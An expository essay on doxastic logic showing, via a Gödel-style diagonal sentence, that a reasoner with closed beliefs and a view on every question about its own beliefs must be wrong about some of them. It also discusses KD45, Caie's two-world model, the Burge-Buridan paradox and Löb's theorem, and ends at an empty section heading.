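# Why a reasoner that settles every question about its own beliefs, and believes all their consequences, must be wrong about some of them

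## Belief sets, closure and introspection

Doxastic logic studies belief (the name comes from the Greek *doxa*, opinion). It shares most of its tools with epistemic logic, which studies knowledge. Medieval philosophers such as William of Ockham and John Buridan worked on problems of this kind. The modern subject grew out of a 1951 study by G.H. von Wright and Jaakko Hintikka's later book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the foundational text of the field according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Logicians in this tradition mostly study an ideal reasoner, which believes every consequence of its beliefs and always knows whether it believes something.

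Suppose a reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs and, for every sentence, has a view on whether it believes that sentence. If its language contains sentences about its own beliefs, and it believes some elementary arithmetic, then at least one of its views about its own beliefs is false. Better evidence or more time to think would not prevent this, because the proof relies on logic alone.

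### The belief set

Philosophers use "believe" to mean, roughly, "take to be the case". An adult is not thinking about most of what she believes at any given moment. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* entry include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. An agent's belief set is the set of all sentences the agent believes in this sense.

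An agent's belief set is closed under entailment when it contains everything that follows logically from the agent's beliefs. For example, if someone with a closed belief set believes that the library shuts at six on Sundays and that today is Sunday, she also believes that the library shuts at six today. People usually draw inferences this simple, but closure also covers the hardest ones. If she believes the axioms of arithmetic, she believes every theorem, including those whose shortest proof would take a thousand years to write out. Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient when it believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs. This is equivalent to closure, because a logical truth follows from any set of premises, including the empty set.

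Some logicians build closure into the definition of a belief set. Caie does this in *Doxastic Logic* when presenting the theory of belief revision, which concerns how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Treating closure as a separate condition lets us ask what happens without it.

A belief set is consistent when it never contains both a sentence and its negation. Someone who checks two calendars and comes to believe both that her dentist's appointment is on Tuesday and that it is not on Tuesday has an inconsistent belief set. This is only a nuisance for her, but an agent whose belief set is both inconsistent and closed believes every sentence, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence. The result does not assume consistency, and an agent that believes every sentence is still wrong about some of its own beliefs. For example, it believes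 that it does not believe that snow is white, when in fact it does.

### Views about one's own beliefs

An agent is introspectively opinionated when, for every sentence, it either believes that it believes the sentence or believes that it does not. These beliefs about its own beliefs may be wrong.

An introspectively opinionated agent needs an opinion on every question about its own beliefs, but not on everything else. A woman who has no idea whether her neighbour is at home believes neither that he is at home nor that he is out. If asked whether she believes he is at home, she can still reply at once that she does not. Logicians call a theory complete when it contains, for every sentence of its language, either that sentence or its negation. If the language includes sentences about the agent's own beliefs, such as "I believe that the neighbour is at home", an agent with a complete belief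 set must be introspectively opinionated. The reverse does not hold, because an introspectively opinionated agent can be ignorant of nearly everything outside itself.

Completeness does not by itself force an agent into error, either. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the example of the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, which is closed, complete, consistent and free of error. An agent could in principle believe exactly those sentences. But the language of arithmetic has no formula for membership in that set, so the agent would have no way to express "I believe X".

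An agent is accurate about its own beliefs when every belief it has of the form "I believe X" or "I do not believe X" is true. For example, a man who believes that his brother is unreliable, but is sure that he does not believe this, is not accurate about his own beliefs. An agent can be accurate about its own beliefs and still be wrong about the weather, history and everything else.

Philosophers disagree about how far introspection can fail. Peter Baumann, in a paper on knowledge of one's own beliefs, argues that nobody can falsely believe that she believes something, which he says goes against what many philosophers and psychologists have thought. He allows that a person can believe something without believing that she believes it. His thesis covers only beliefs of the form "I believe X", not false beliefs of the form "I do not believe X", like the one about the brother.

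Much of the literature works with two conditions that are stronger than opinionation, because they require the agent to have the right view about its beliefs and not just some view. Positive introspection is the condition that if the agent believes X, it believes that it believes X. Negative introspection is the condition that if the agent does not believe X, it believes that it does not believe X. *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* (2020) gives an everyday example of positive introspection failing, in which Mary believes that it is raining but does not believe that she believes it. This is coherent because a belief about rain and a belief about that belief are different mental states. Mary may never have considered what she believes about the weather, in which case she is not opinionated. Or she may believe that she does *not* believe that it is raining, in which case she has a view,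 as opinionation requires, but it is false.

An agent that satisfies both introspection conditions is introspectively opinionated, because it either believes X or does not, and in each case it has the matching belief about itself. If it is also consistent, it is accurate. Suppose it believed "I believe X" without believing X. Negative introspection would also give it the belief "I do not believe X", making it inconsistent. A false belief "I do not believe X" would make it inconsistent in the same way, through positive introspection. Conversely, an opinionated and accurate agent satisfies both introspection conditions, because it has a view about whether it believes each sentence, and that view is correct.

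### Sentences about sentences

The result applies to an agent whose language contains sentences about what that agent believes. Kurt Gödel's method of code numbers shows how little this takes. In his scheme each symbol of arithmetic has a number: "0" has 1 and "=" has 5, for instance. To code a string of symbols, one takes the prime numbers in order, raises each to the number of the corresponding symbol, and multiplies. The sentence "0 = 0" becomes

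2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, so anyone who has the number 2430 can recover the sentence. The coding turns properties of expressions into properties of numbers. For example, a number codes a variable exactly when it equals 2 to the power 12 + 2*y* for some *y*, and arithmetic can express this condition. Arithmetic can also express every other property of sentences that a mechanical procedure can check.

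Logicians write ⌜X⌝ for the numeral that stands for the code of X, and treat the corners like quotation marks. We add to the language a belief predicate, Bel(x), which is true of a number exactly when that number codes a sentence in the agent's belief set. Then Bel(⌜X⌝) expresses "I believe X", and ¬Bel(⌜X⌝), where ¬ means "not", expresses "I do not believe X". We don't need to add a predicate if the agent's beliefs are exactly the consequences of a list of axioms that a machine could check, because arithmetic already contains a formula for "follows from these axioms" that can serve as Bel.

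The diagonal lemma is a theorem about languages that contain arithmetic. For any condition A(x) that the language can express, there is a sentence D for which elementary arithmetic proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ↔ means "if and only if". D is equivalent to the claim that D itself meets the condition.

The trick behind the lemma also works in English, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows with the example of provability. Take a predicate and apply it to its own quotation: "'is English' is English", or "'is made of stone' is made of stone". Call the resulting sentence the diagonalisation of the predicate. Here is the same construction with belief in the place of provability. Start from the predicate "has a diagonalisation that I do not believe" and diagonalise it:

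"Has a diagonalisation that I do not believe" has a diagonalisation that I do not believe.

The sentence just displayed is about the diagonalisation of the predicate in quotation marks, which is that same sentence. It is therefore true exactly when I do not believe it, even though it does not contain the words "this sentence".

Arithmetic uses code numbers, rather than quotation marks, to refer to formulas. The code of a predicate can be turned mechanically into the code of its diagonalisation, so arithmetic has a formula Diag(x, y) for "y codes the diagonalisation of the predicate with code x". Let F(x) be the formula "there is a y such that Diag(x, y) and A(y)", and let D be the diagonalisation of F. Then D is equivalent to the claim that the diagonalisation of F, which is D itself, meets condition A.

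The result about belief requires the equivalence to be provable as well as true, because the agent must believe it. Raatikainen (2015), in *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, gives the formal steps. A theory with enough arithmetic can prove that the construction yields one particular number and no other, and the equivalence then follows by a little logic. An agent whose belief set is closed and includes this much arithmetic therefore believes the equivalence.

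Gödel applied the lemma to the condition "is not provable" and obtained a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Applying it to "I do not believe x" yields the sentence β:

β ↔ ¬Bel(⌜β⌝).

β is provably equivalent to "I do not believe β". Caie reaches a close variant by a shorter route. He adds a truth predicate to the language and simply stipulates that a certain name refers to the sentence "I don't believe that this sentence is true". He calls such sentences Burge-Buridan sentences, after Tyler Burge, who discussed them in 1978 and credited the puzzle to the medieval logician.

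β resembles the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction whether one assumes that it is true or that it is not. β is tamer. Either the agent's belief set contains β, in which case β is false, or it does not, in which case β is true, and nothing is paradoxical about either case. Self-reference is often harmless in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) has the example "This sentence contains four words", which is merely false. The difficulty with β begins when the agent has to form a view on whether it believes β.

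### Belief as an operator

Most logicians who study ideal belief use an operator B that attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, instead of a predicate that applies to the sentence's code. BX means "the agent believes X", and BBX means "the agent believes that it believes X". B is a modal operator, and the classic example of one is "necessarily".

Logicians interpret B using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. At each world, the agent leaves open the worlds compatible with everything it believes there. The agent believes X exactly when X is true in every world it leaves open.

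The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic logic illustrates the idea with Zoe, who wants to know whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog, which makes four possible worlds. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she hears the hen, which always clucks. The dog never barks, so she leaves open two worlds, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She believes that there is a hen because both worlds contain one, and she has no belief about the dog because only one contains a dog. The entry uses the case for knowledge, which requires the actual world to be among the open ones, but belief does not require this. If the clucking came from a recording and the yard were empty, Zoe would still believe, wrongly, that there was a hen.

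Four axioms, with their traditional labels, describe the ideal believer. The arrow means "if … then".

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | What it requires of the worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(X → Y) → (BX → BY) | An agent that believes "if X then Y" and believes X also believes Y | Nothing |
| D | BX → ¬B¬X | The agent's beliefs are consistent | The agent always leaves at least one world open |
| 4 | BX → BBX | Positive introspection | Whatever is open from an open world is already open |
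| 5 | ¬BX → B¬BX | Negative introspection | Any two open worlds are open from each other |

Closure holds in all of these models, because if X and "if X then Y" are both true in every open world, so is Y, and a logical truth is true in every world. The introspection axioms depend on how the worlds connect. For axiom 4, suppose that the agent believes X. Any world it would leave open from an open world is already open, so X is true there as well. The agent therefore believes X in every open world, which means that it believes that it believes X. For axiom 5, suppose that X is false in some open world. That world is also open from every open world, so the agent fails to believe X in all of them, which means that it believes that it does not believe X.

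The logic with all four axioms is called KD45. The agent leaves open a set of worlds, and in each of those worlds it leaves open the same set. All of these worlds can differ from the actual one about the yard, but not about what the agent believes. Caie stresses that the standard logic of belief has no axiom BX → X, so an ideal belief state may contain errors, but in KD45 none of them concerns whether the agent believes a given sentence. KD45 can describe an agent that is closed, opinionated and accurate about itself without contradiction because its basic language has no names for sentences and hence no β.

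### Why theorists idealise

No human being satisfies these axioms. Hintikka warned early in *Knowledge and Belief* that a person who knows *p* may not know *q*, even if *q* follows from *p*, because he may not see that it follows. He proposed to read the theory as an account of what a person can defend given what he already accepts. On this reading, someone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory but denies a theorem that takes many steps to prove is not irrational, but his denial is "indefensible", meaning that enough reasoning would oblige him to withdraw it. Critics objected that calling the denial indefensible treats a limit of the person's reasoning as a fault in the proposition.

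Hintikka's own ideal was also less demanding than KD45. He accepted positive introspection but argued against negative introspection for knowledge, and the closest modern match to his logic of belief is KD4, which lacks axiom 5. KD45 became the usual choice later. Negative introspection suits computer scientists and game theorists who want to model agents that reason about their own information as thoroughly as logic allows.

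Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, compares such a model to the idealised models of the sciences, which describe real things by simplifying them. Caie similarly thinks it is a mistake to ask which logic of ideal belief is correct, because each set of axioms specifies a type of idealised state that is useful for some purposes and not for others. On this view, the result about β shows that certain idealisations cannot be combined. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis made the bolder claim that the nature of belief itself makes possible-worlds models appropriate for actual believers, although both accepted that people must in some sense have contradictory beliefs or miss consequences of their beliefs.

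The axioms can also serve as norms for what a rational agent ought to believe. Caie warns against confusing these norms with a description of an ideal agent. An ideal agent would presumably believe that it is ideal, but ordinary people who want to be rational should not believe this about themselves. A philosopher who takes closure, opinionation and accuracy to be requirements of reason therefore has to argue for each of them. If all three are requirements, an agent whose language contains β cannot meet them all.

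## The proof that the three conditions conflict

Suppose an agent's language has the belief predicate Bel, and its beliefs include enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma. The lemma gives a sentence β that is provably equivalent to ¬Bel(⌜β⌝), the statement that the agent does not believe β. If the agent's belief set is closed under entailment and the agent is introspectively opinionated, then it has a false belief about whether it believes β, so it is not accurate about its own beliefs.

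The proof checks every view that the agent could have about β.

1. The agent believes β ↔ ¬Bel(⌜β⌝), because elementary arithmetic proves this biconditional and the agent's belief set is closed.
2. The agent believes "I do not believe β" or it believes "I believe β", because it is opinionated.
3. Suppose it believes "I do not believe β". Together with the biconditional this entails β, so by closure the agent believes β. Its belief "I do not believe β" is therefore false.
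4. Suppose it believes "I believe β" but does not in fact believe β. Then its belief "I believe β" is false.
5. Suppose it believes "I believe β" and does in fact believe β. Together with the biconditional, β entails "I do not believe β", so by closure the agent believes that as well. This belief is false, because the agent believes β.

These suppositions cover every case, so the agent always has at least one false belief about itself.

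Line 3 is surprising because an agent with no evidence about some matter can normally conclude, correctly, that it has no belief about it. The woman with no idea whether her neighbour is at home can safely conclude this because nothing about the neighbour follows from her conclusion. But β follows from "I do not believe β", so an agent that reaches this conclusion and believes what follows from it also believes β, which makes the conclusion false.

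Proofs in this area usually assume consistency. The theorem does not need it as a fourth condition, because closure and accuracy already imply it. An inconsistent agent with closed beliefs is always wrong about some of them.

### What the proof uses

The proof requires far less than full closure and opinionation. The agent only has to believe one biconditional, draw one-step inferences from it (from "I do not believe β" to β, and from β to "I do not believe β"), and have a view on whether it believes one sentence. An agent that does these things is wrong about β even if it misses most consequences of its beliefs and has never considered most questions about itself. So real people are not safe from this error merely because they fall short of the logicians' ideal. Someone who reads the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" can see without any arithmetic that it is true exactly when she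 does not believe it, and the inferences she then needs are very short.

The conflict arises even if the biconditional is false, as long as the agent believes it. Suppose a football fan is convinced that her team will win the final if and only if she does not believe that it will. If she decides that she does not believe it will win, she can infer that it will, and she is then wrong about what she believes. If she decides that she does believe it will win, either she does not believe it, and is wrong, or she does believe it, and can infer that she does not, which is also wrong. This happens whatever the result of the match. The fan can avoid the error by giving up her superstition, but a closed agent that believes elementary arithmetic cannot give up the biconditional about β, because arithmetic entails it.

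The proof needs a form of the diagonal lemma in which the biconditional is provable, and logicians took some time to reach it. Peter Smith's *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem* examines the common view that Rudolf Carnap proved the lemma in 1934, and finds that Carnap proved only that, for every condition, some sentence is true exactly when it meets that condition. Carnap did not show that a theory of arithmetic can prove this equivalence, and neither did J. Barkley Rosser in his 1939 exposition. With only the weaker version, β would be true exactly when the agent did not believe it, but the agent might be unaware of this. It could then correctly believe "I do not believe β" without any reason to infer β.

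### Any two of the conditions are compatible

An agent can meet any two of the three conditions if it gives up the remaining one.

An agent that believes exactly the sentences that would be true if it had no beliefs satisfies closure and opinionation but not accuracy. It believes every truth of arithmetic and, for every sentence X, it believes "I do not believe X". Its belief set is closed and consistent because it consists of everything true in a single possible situation. The agent therefore has a view on every question about its own beliefs, and that view is right for every sentence it does not believe and wrong for every sentence it does. It believes β, because β would be true if it had no beliefs, so it is wrong about whether it believes β. Caie uses a model with only two possible worlds to describe a less extreme agent of this type.

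An agent can satisfy both closure and accuracy if it leaves open some questions about its own beliefs. For example, an agent that believes exactly the theorems of standard arithmetic has no view on whether it believes β.

An agent can be opinionated and accurate if it does not always believe what follows from its beliefs. It can then correctly believe "I do not believe β" without inferring β. We can construct such a belief set by going through all sentences in order of their code numbers. We include each sentence of the form "I believe X" or "I do not believe X" if it is true, and leave out all others. When we reach a sentence of either form, we have already settled whether the agent believes X, because the sentence contains the numeral for X's code and so has a larger code than X.

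### Agents whose beliefs a program can list

Another proof, which uses the theory of computation and does not mention β, works for many agents. Suppose that a program can print the agent's beliefs one after another so that each eventually appears. This is possible for an agent that believes exactly the consequences of a list of axioms that a machine can check. Heck (2022) explains in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* that a program can work through all possible proofs from the axioms and write down the last line of each.

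Listing a set of sentences is easier than deciding it. A program decides a set if, given any sentence, it eventually answers correctly whether the sentence is in the set. A list gives only the positive answers, because a sentence that has not appeared after a billion lines may still appear on the next one.

But if the agent is opinionated and accurate, the list is enough to decide its belief set. To find out whether the agent believes X, we can run the program until it prints either "I believe X" or "I do not believe X". One of them must appear because the agent is opinionated, and it must be true because the agent is accurate. Heck uses the same kind of search, waiting for a proof of X or of its negation, to show that every complete theory with checkable axioms is decidable.

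However, no program can decide a belief set that is closed, consistent and includes basic arithmetic. The arithmetic can be as weak as a theory called Q, or Robinson arithmetic, which *Finding the limit of incompleteness I* (2019) traces to a 1953 book by Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson. Its axioms are a few elementary facts about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. Q cannot even prove that 0 + x = x for every number x, as one of Heck's exercises asks the reader to show. But it can represent every property of numbers that a program can check, meaning that there is a formula that Q proves of each number with the property and disproves of each number without it.

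To see why the belief set is undecidable, suppose a program could decide it. Then there would be a formula M(x) such that the agent believes M(⌜X⌝) for every sentence X that it believes, and ¬M(⌜X⌝) for every sentence X that it does not. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that is provably equivalent to ¬M(⌜G⌝). If the agent believes G, it believes both M(⌜G⌝) and ¬M(⌜G⌝), so it is inconsistent. If it does not believe G, it believes ¬M(⌜G⌝), which implies G, so by closure it also believes G. Both cases are impossible for a closed and consistent agent. An agent that met all three conditions would be consistent, and its belief set would be both decidable and undecidable, so no such agent exists.

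This proof depends on the agent knowing enough arithmetic. *Finding the limit of incompleteness I* reports that if we remove any axiom of Q, we can extend the rest to a complete, decidable theory. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is also complete, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* mentions, and therefore decidable. An agent whose mathematics went no further than Presburger arithmetic could have beliefs that were closed, consistent and decidable.

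The argument does, however, apply to some agents that cannot express β. Suppose an agent's language has the operator B of standard doxastic logic in place of the predicate Bel, so the agent can say "I believe that 2 + 2 = 4" but cannot use code numbers to talk about its own beliefs. The diagonal lemma then does not produce β. But if the agent's beliefs are closed and include Q, and a program can list them, the search described above still works. If the agent had a correct view on whether it believed each sentence of arithmetic, the search would decide which of these sentences it believed, and no program can do that. The agent must therefore have a false view, or no view, about whether it believes some sentence of pure arithmetic. This is compatible with the consistency of KD45, which does not require that a program can list the agent's beliefs.

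The proof from β does not require this either. It covers an agent that believes every truth of arithmetic, even though no program could list those truths, provided that the agent's language also has the predicate Bel.

### The result as a lemma about theories

Logicians have long known the theorem as a fact about formal theories. A formula M(x) represents membership in a theory when the theory contains M(⌜X⌝) for every sentence X that it contains, and ¬M(⌜X⌝) for every sentence X that it does not contain. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* proves that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma has such a formula. The textbook calls this Tarski's theorem, after a 1933 publication, although that name more often refers to a result about truth.

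The lemma becomes a statement about belief when the theory is an agent's belief set and M is the predicate Bel. The agent satisfies positive introspection if its belief set contains Bel(⌜X⌝) for every sentence X in the set, and negative introspection if it contains ¬Bel(⌜X⌝) for every sentence X not in the set. The lemma therefore implies that no closed and consistent agent with this much arithmetic satisfies both. For a consistent agent, satisfying both is equivalent to being opinionated and accurate, so the lemma and the theorem about belief imply each other.

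The same lemma appears under several names. According to *An Intuitively Complete Analysis of Godel's Incompleteness* (2015), Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson proved in their 1953 book that no consistent theory can define both its diagonal function (which turns a formula's code into the code of that formula's diagonalisation) and the set of its own valid sentences. Heck, whose notes draw on the logic textbook by George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey, states that no consistent theory containing Q can represent the set of its own theorems, and leaves most of the proof as an exercise. Smith proves the lemma in a few lines in a footnote and calls the argument trivial.

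The lemma does not require the theory to have axioms that a machine can check, so it applies to the set of all true sentences of arithmetic. A sentence of arithmetic belongs to that theory exactly when it is true, so the lemma becomes Tarski's better-known theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. This is why the agent that believes exactly the truths of arithmetic has no formula for "I believe X".

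An exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* separates the two halves of the definition. A theory can have a formula W(x) such that the theory contains W(⌜X⌝) exactly when it contains X. An agent with a belief predicate like this satisfies positive introspection and is right whenever it believes "I believe X". The lemma does not rule this out, because the formula need not give the agent any views about what it does not believe. But the exercise shows that a consistent theory of this kind contains neither the sentence that corresponds to β nor its negation. If the agent believed β, it would believe both "I believe β" and "I do not believe β". If it believed that β was false, it would believe "I believe β", and so it would also believe β. An agent can therefore recognise all of its own beliefs without error, but only if it remains undecided about β.

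### The Burge-Buridan paradox

Among philosophers the problem has a separate history as a paradox. John Buridan discussed self-referential sentences in the last chapter of his *Sophismata*, a fourteenth-century collection of logical puzzles. One of the puzzles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the structure of a postcard whose front reads "the sentence on the back side is true" and whose back reads "the sentence on the front side is false". Buridan was later neglected until modern logicians took an interest in his paradoxes. The modern discussion of the puzzle about belief began with Burge's "Buridan and Epistemic Paradox" (1978), and he returned to it in "Epistemic Paradox" (1984). Earl Conee and Roy Sorensen discussed it later in the 1980s.

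A better-known related paradox is the paradox of the knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It concerns the sentence "This sentence is not known by anyone". If the sentence were false, someone would know it, and since nobody can know a falsehood, it would be true. So it must be true. But anyone who follows this reasoning has proved the sentence and therefore knows it, which makes it false. The argument relies on the principle that whatever someone knows is true. Beliefs can be false, so a paradox about belief needs a different assumption.

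The Oxford University Press blog post *Two paradoxes of belief* starts from the principle that if you believe that you do not believe something, then you do not believe it. This is the part of accuracy that concerns non-belief. The post also assumes closure and the rule that you believe whatever is provable. Its sentence S is "It is not the case that I believe S". Suppose that I believe S. By closure I believe that I do not believe S, so by the principle about non-belief I do not believe S, which contradicts the supposition. So I do not believe S. Since I have just proved this, I believe it, and by closure I believe S, which contradicts what I proved.

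The argument does not assume opinionation, so it looks stronger than the theorem, but the step "since I have just proved this, I believe it" needs another assumption. The proof used my accuracy about non-belief as a premise, so I am committed to its conclusion only if I *believe* that I am accurate in this way. An agent that is accurate without believing so need not take this step. It can lack a belief in S and have no view on whether it believes S, without contradiction. In effect, the post assumes that the agent trusts its own introspection instead of assuming that it has a view about S.

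The post also suggests that people always believe some things that they think they do not believe, and always fail to notice that they do not believe certain others. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because the agent that takes itself to have no beliefs makes only the first mistake. It denies beliefs that it has, but never fails to notice that it does not believe something.

Caie's version assumes that an ideal agent, Alpha, is consistent, closed and logically omniscient, and satisfies positive introspection. Let T be the claim that his Burge-Buridan sentence, "I don't believe that this sentence is true", is true. Then T is equivalent to "Alpha does not believe T". Caie counts this equivalence as a logical truth, so Alpha believes it.

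Suppose Alpha believes T. By closure Alpha believes that it does not believe T, and by positive introspection it believes that it does believe T. Its beliefs are therefore inconsistent, contrary to the assumption. Now suppose Alpha does not believe T. Caie then writes that "it follows by closure" that Alpha believes T, which contradicts the supposition.

Closure does not justify this last step. It takes us only from some of Alpha's beliefs to others, and Alpha may not be aware that it does not believe T. For example, with β in place of T, an agent that believes exactly the theorems of standard arithmetic is closed and consistent, satisfies positive introspection, and does not believe β, yet no contradiction follows.

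Negative introspection would fill the gap. If Alpha does not believe T, it would believe that it does not believe T, and so by closure it would believe T. But adding negative introspection makes Alpha satisfy all the conditions of KD45. Alpha is then opinionated and accurate, so the argument becomes another proof of the theorem.

The gap also closes if Alpha meets Caie's conditions at every possible world in the model, as it does in his models of ideal belief. An agent that meets these conditions cannot believe T, as shown above. Alpha therefore does not believe T in any world compatible with its beliefs, so it believes that it does not believe T, and by closure it believes T. Caie's conclusion is correct for his models. But the argument assumes that Alpha meets the conditions in every world compatible with its beliefs, which means that Alpha believes that it meets them. This is similar to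 the hidden assumption in the blog post, except that it concerns consistency and positive introspection instead of accuracy about non-belief.

Caie also relates his sentence, T, to G.E. Moore's famous "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". Since T is equivalent to "I do not believe T", each is also equivalent to "T, but I do not believe T", which has Moore's form. Ordinary sentences of this form cause an ideal agent no difficulty, because it can avoid believing them. It can believe "I do not believe that it is raining" without believing that it is raining. In Caie's sentence the two halves are equivalent, so an agent that believes all the consequences of its beliefs cannot believe that it does not believe T without also believing T.

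*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives a similar conflict from Löb's theorem. Martin Löb proved the theorem for arithmetic in 1955. *The Unprovability of Consistency* recounts that he was answering Leon Henkin's question about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Applied to belief, the theorem implies that an agent that believes "if I believe X, then X" also believes X. This holds for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences, have closed beliefs, satisfy positive introspection, and believe the principles of their own logic of belief.

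An agent that reasons in KD45 in this way believes axiom D, the axiom that it has no contradictory beliefs. Let X be the contradiction "0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0". The agent believes that it does not believe X, so by closure it believes "if I believe X, then X", because a conditional with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem it then believes X, so its beliefs are inconsistent. The paper says that the logic "crashes", and shows that a logic of knowledge and belief by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann does too.

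This argument does not use negative introspection, so it also rules out KD4, the logic closest to Hintikka's own view of belief. The blog post leaves its readers to work out whether positive introspection leads to a paradox under the post's other assumptions. This argument shows that it does, provided that the agent believes that it is consistent and satisfies positive introspection. The theorem about β instead requires the agent to have a view on whether it believes β. It does not assume that the agent believes anything about its own consistency or reliability, so an agent that doubted its own consistency would still be wrong about itself if it had such a view.

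## The view that an ideal reasoner can be wrong about its own beliefs

One response to the theorem is to accept that an ideal reasoner can be wrong about its own beliefs. A reasoner can stay closed and introspectively opinionated if it gives up accuracy, and a defender can say that accuracy was never part of the ideal. Doxastic logicians already allow an ideal reasoner to be wrong about the weather, because its evidence may mislead it. Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, suggests that weak introspection is more like bad eyesight than like believing a contradiction. If so, an agent that is wrong about its own beliefs has made a factual mistake, but its reasoning may still be flawless.

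An opinionated agent's error is more excusable than a short-sighted person's. The person could see better, but whichever answer the agent gives about whether it believes β turns out false once it draws the consequences. *Mind and Paradox* derives a more general limit from the sentence B, "No one believes B". If someone believes B, that person believes a falsehood, and if nobody does, B is a truth that everyone misses. So no cognitive system can believe all truths and nothing else. If every reasoner must either believe a falsehood or miss a truth, it is not obvious that missing a truth is better.

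### Caie's two-world model

Caie describes an agent of this kind using a model with two possible worlds. At each world, the agent considers only the other world possible, so it believes exactly the sentences that are true at that other world. In the table, β stands for Caie's version of the sentence.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is β true? | Yes | No |
| Does the agent believe β? | No, it believes that β is false | Yes |
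| Its view about whether it believes β | "I believe β" | "I do not believe β" |
| Why this view is false | It does not believe β | It believes β |

At world 1, the agent leaves open only world 2, where β is false and the agent believes β. It therefore believes that β is false and that it believes β. At world 2, it leaves open only world 1, where β is true and the agent does not believe β, so it believes β and believes that it does not believe β. At both worlds, β is true exactly when the agent does not believe it, so the agent always believes this biconditional. Its beliefs are closed, as in every possible-worlds model, and consistent, because it always leaves a world open. The agent is opinionated because the one world it leaves open settles every question.

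The two worlds match the two ways a consistent agent can be wrong in the proof. At world 1 the agent believes "I believe β" but does not believe β. At world 2 it believes "I do not believe β" and so believes β. The proof also covered an agent that believes both β and "I believe β", but that agent is inconsistent, so no world is compatible with its beliefs.

Caie's agent is wrong about whether it believes certain other sentences, too. At each world, it believes "I believe X" exactly when X is true at that world, but it believes X exactly when X is true at the other world. So it is right about whether it believes X when X has the same truth value at both worlds, and wrong otherwise. If there is a hen in the yard at both worlds, the agent believes that there is a hen, and correctly believes that it believes this. But it is wrong about whether it believes the negation of β, just as it is about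 β. At world 1, for example, it believes that β is false, and also believes "I do not believe that β is false".

The agent is aware that it makes mistakes, but it misidentifies them. At world 1, it does not believe β but wrongly thinks that it does. Because it takes itself to be at world 2, it thinks it makes the opposite mistake of believing β while denying that it does. Rieger would count the agent's awareness that it makes mistakes in its favour. He objects to KD45 because its agents believe "if I believe X, then X is true" for every sentence X, whereas a fallible agent should ideally be aware that it is fallible. Caie's agent avoids this fault, since at each world it believes that one of its beliefs is false.

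### The Moorean form of the error

A closed and opinionated agent that believes the biconditional always has a Moorean belief. If it believes "I do not believe β", it infers β, so it believes "β, but I do not believe β". If it believes "I believe β", it infers that β is false, so it believes "I believe β, but β is false". Philosophers call the first kind of Moorean belief omissive and the second commissive.

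This weakens the comparison with eyesight. Rieger does not think rationality requires good introspection, but he does think it requires avoiding Moorean beliefs. An omissive Moorean belief, such as "The sun is shining, but I do not believe that it is", is always false, because believing the first half makes the second half false. Rieger shows that if an agent has closed beliefs and believes itself consistent, then whenever it has a commissive belief, such as "The sun is shining, but I believe that it is not", it also has an omissive one. Any such agent with a Moorean belief must therefore believe something false.

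Someone who thinks an ideal reasoner can be wrong about its own beliefs can reply that this reasoning assumes the agent could avoid a false belief. It could in the sun example, by giving up either half of its belief. But an opinionated agent will have a false belief whatever it decides about β, so the certainty of being wrong doesn't favour one decision over another, though it may be a reason not to decide.

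In *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, Smithies gives a different account of what is wrong with omissive beliefs. He points out that a belief can make itself false without being irrational. If amnesia made Moore forget his own name, he could rationally believe "Moore doesn't believe it's raining, but it is". According to Smithies, the omissive belief is irrational because a person can know that she has it, and can then work out that it is false. At world 2, Caie's agent cannot work this out, because it thinks it does not believe β. Whether its belief is irrational then depends on whether it ought to have known what it believed.

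### Telling the agent the truth

Suppose the agent is at world 1, where β is true, and a reliable friend tells it so. If the agent accepts this, it believes β, which makes β false. It also infers from β that it does not believe β, so it is in the situation of world 2. If the friend then tells it that β is false, it gives up β and infers "I believe β", which puts it back in the situation of world 1. Each of the friend's statements is true until the agent accepts it.

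Caie calls a sentence self-refuting if it is true but becomes false when the agent learns it. An example is "It is raining, but Alpha does not believe that it is raining." After hearing this, Alpha can settle into a stable set of beliefs by believing that it is raining and that it believes so, but no stable set of beliefs is available for β.

Caie usually models learning by deleting every world where the new information is false. If the agent at world 1 learned β this way, it would lose the only world it leaves open and end up believing everything. To stay consistent, it must give up its belief that β is false.

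The agent can correct its mistakes in hindsight. Caie suggests that what someone learns from a Moorean sentence is a claim about a particular time, such as that it was raining at noon and she did not then believe it. This claim stays true, and she can keep believing it all afternoon. If we read β as a claim about what the agent believes at noon, the agent can find out at one o'clock whether β was true and be right about it from then on. But at one o'clock it will be wrong about the corresponding sentence for that time.

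### How far the error can be confined

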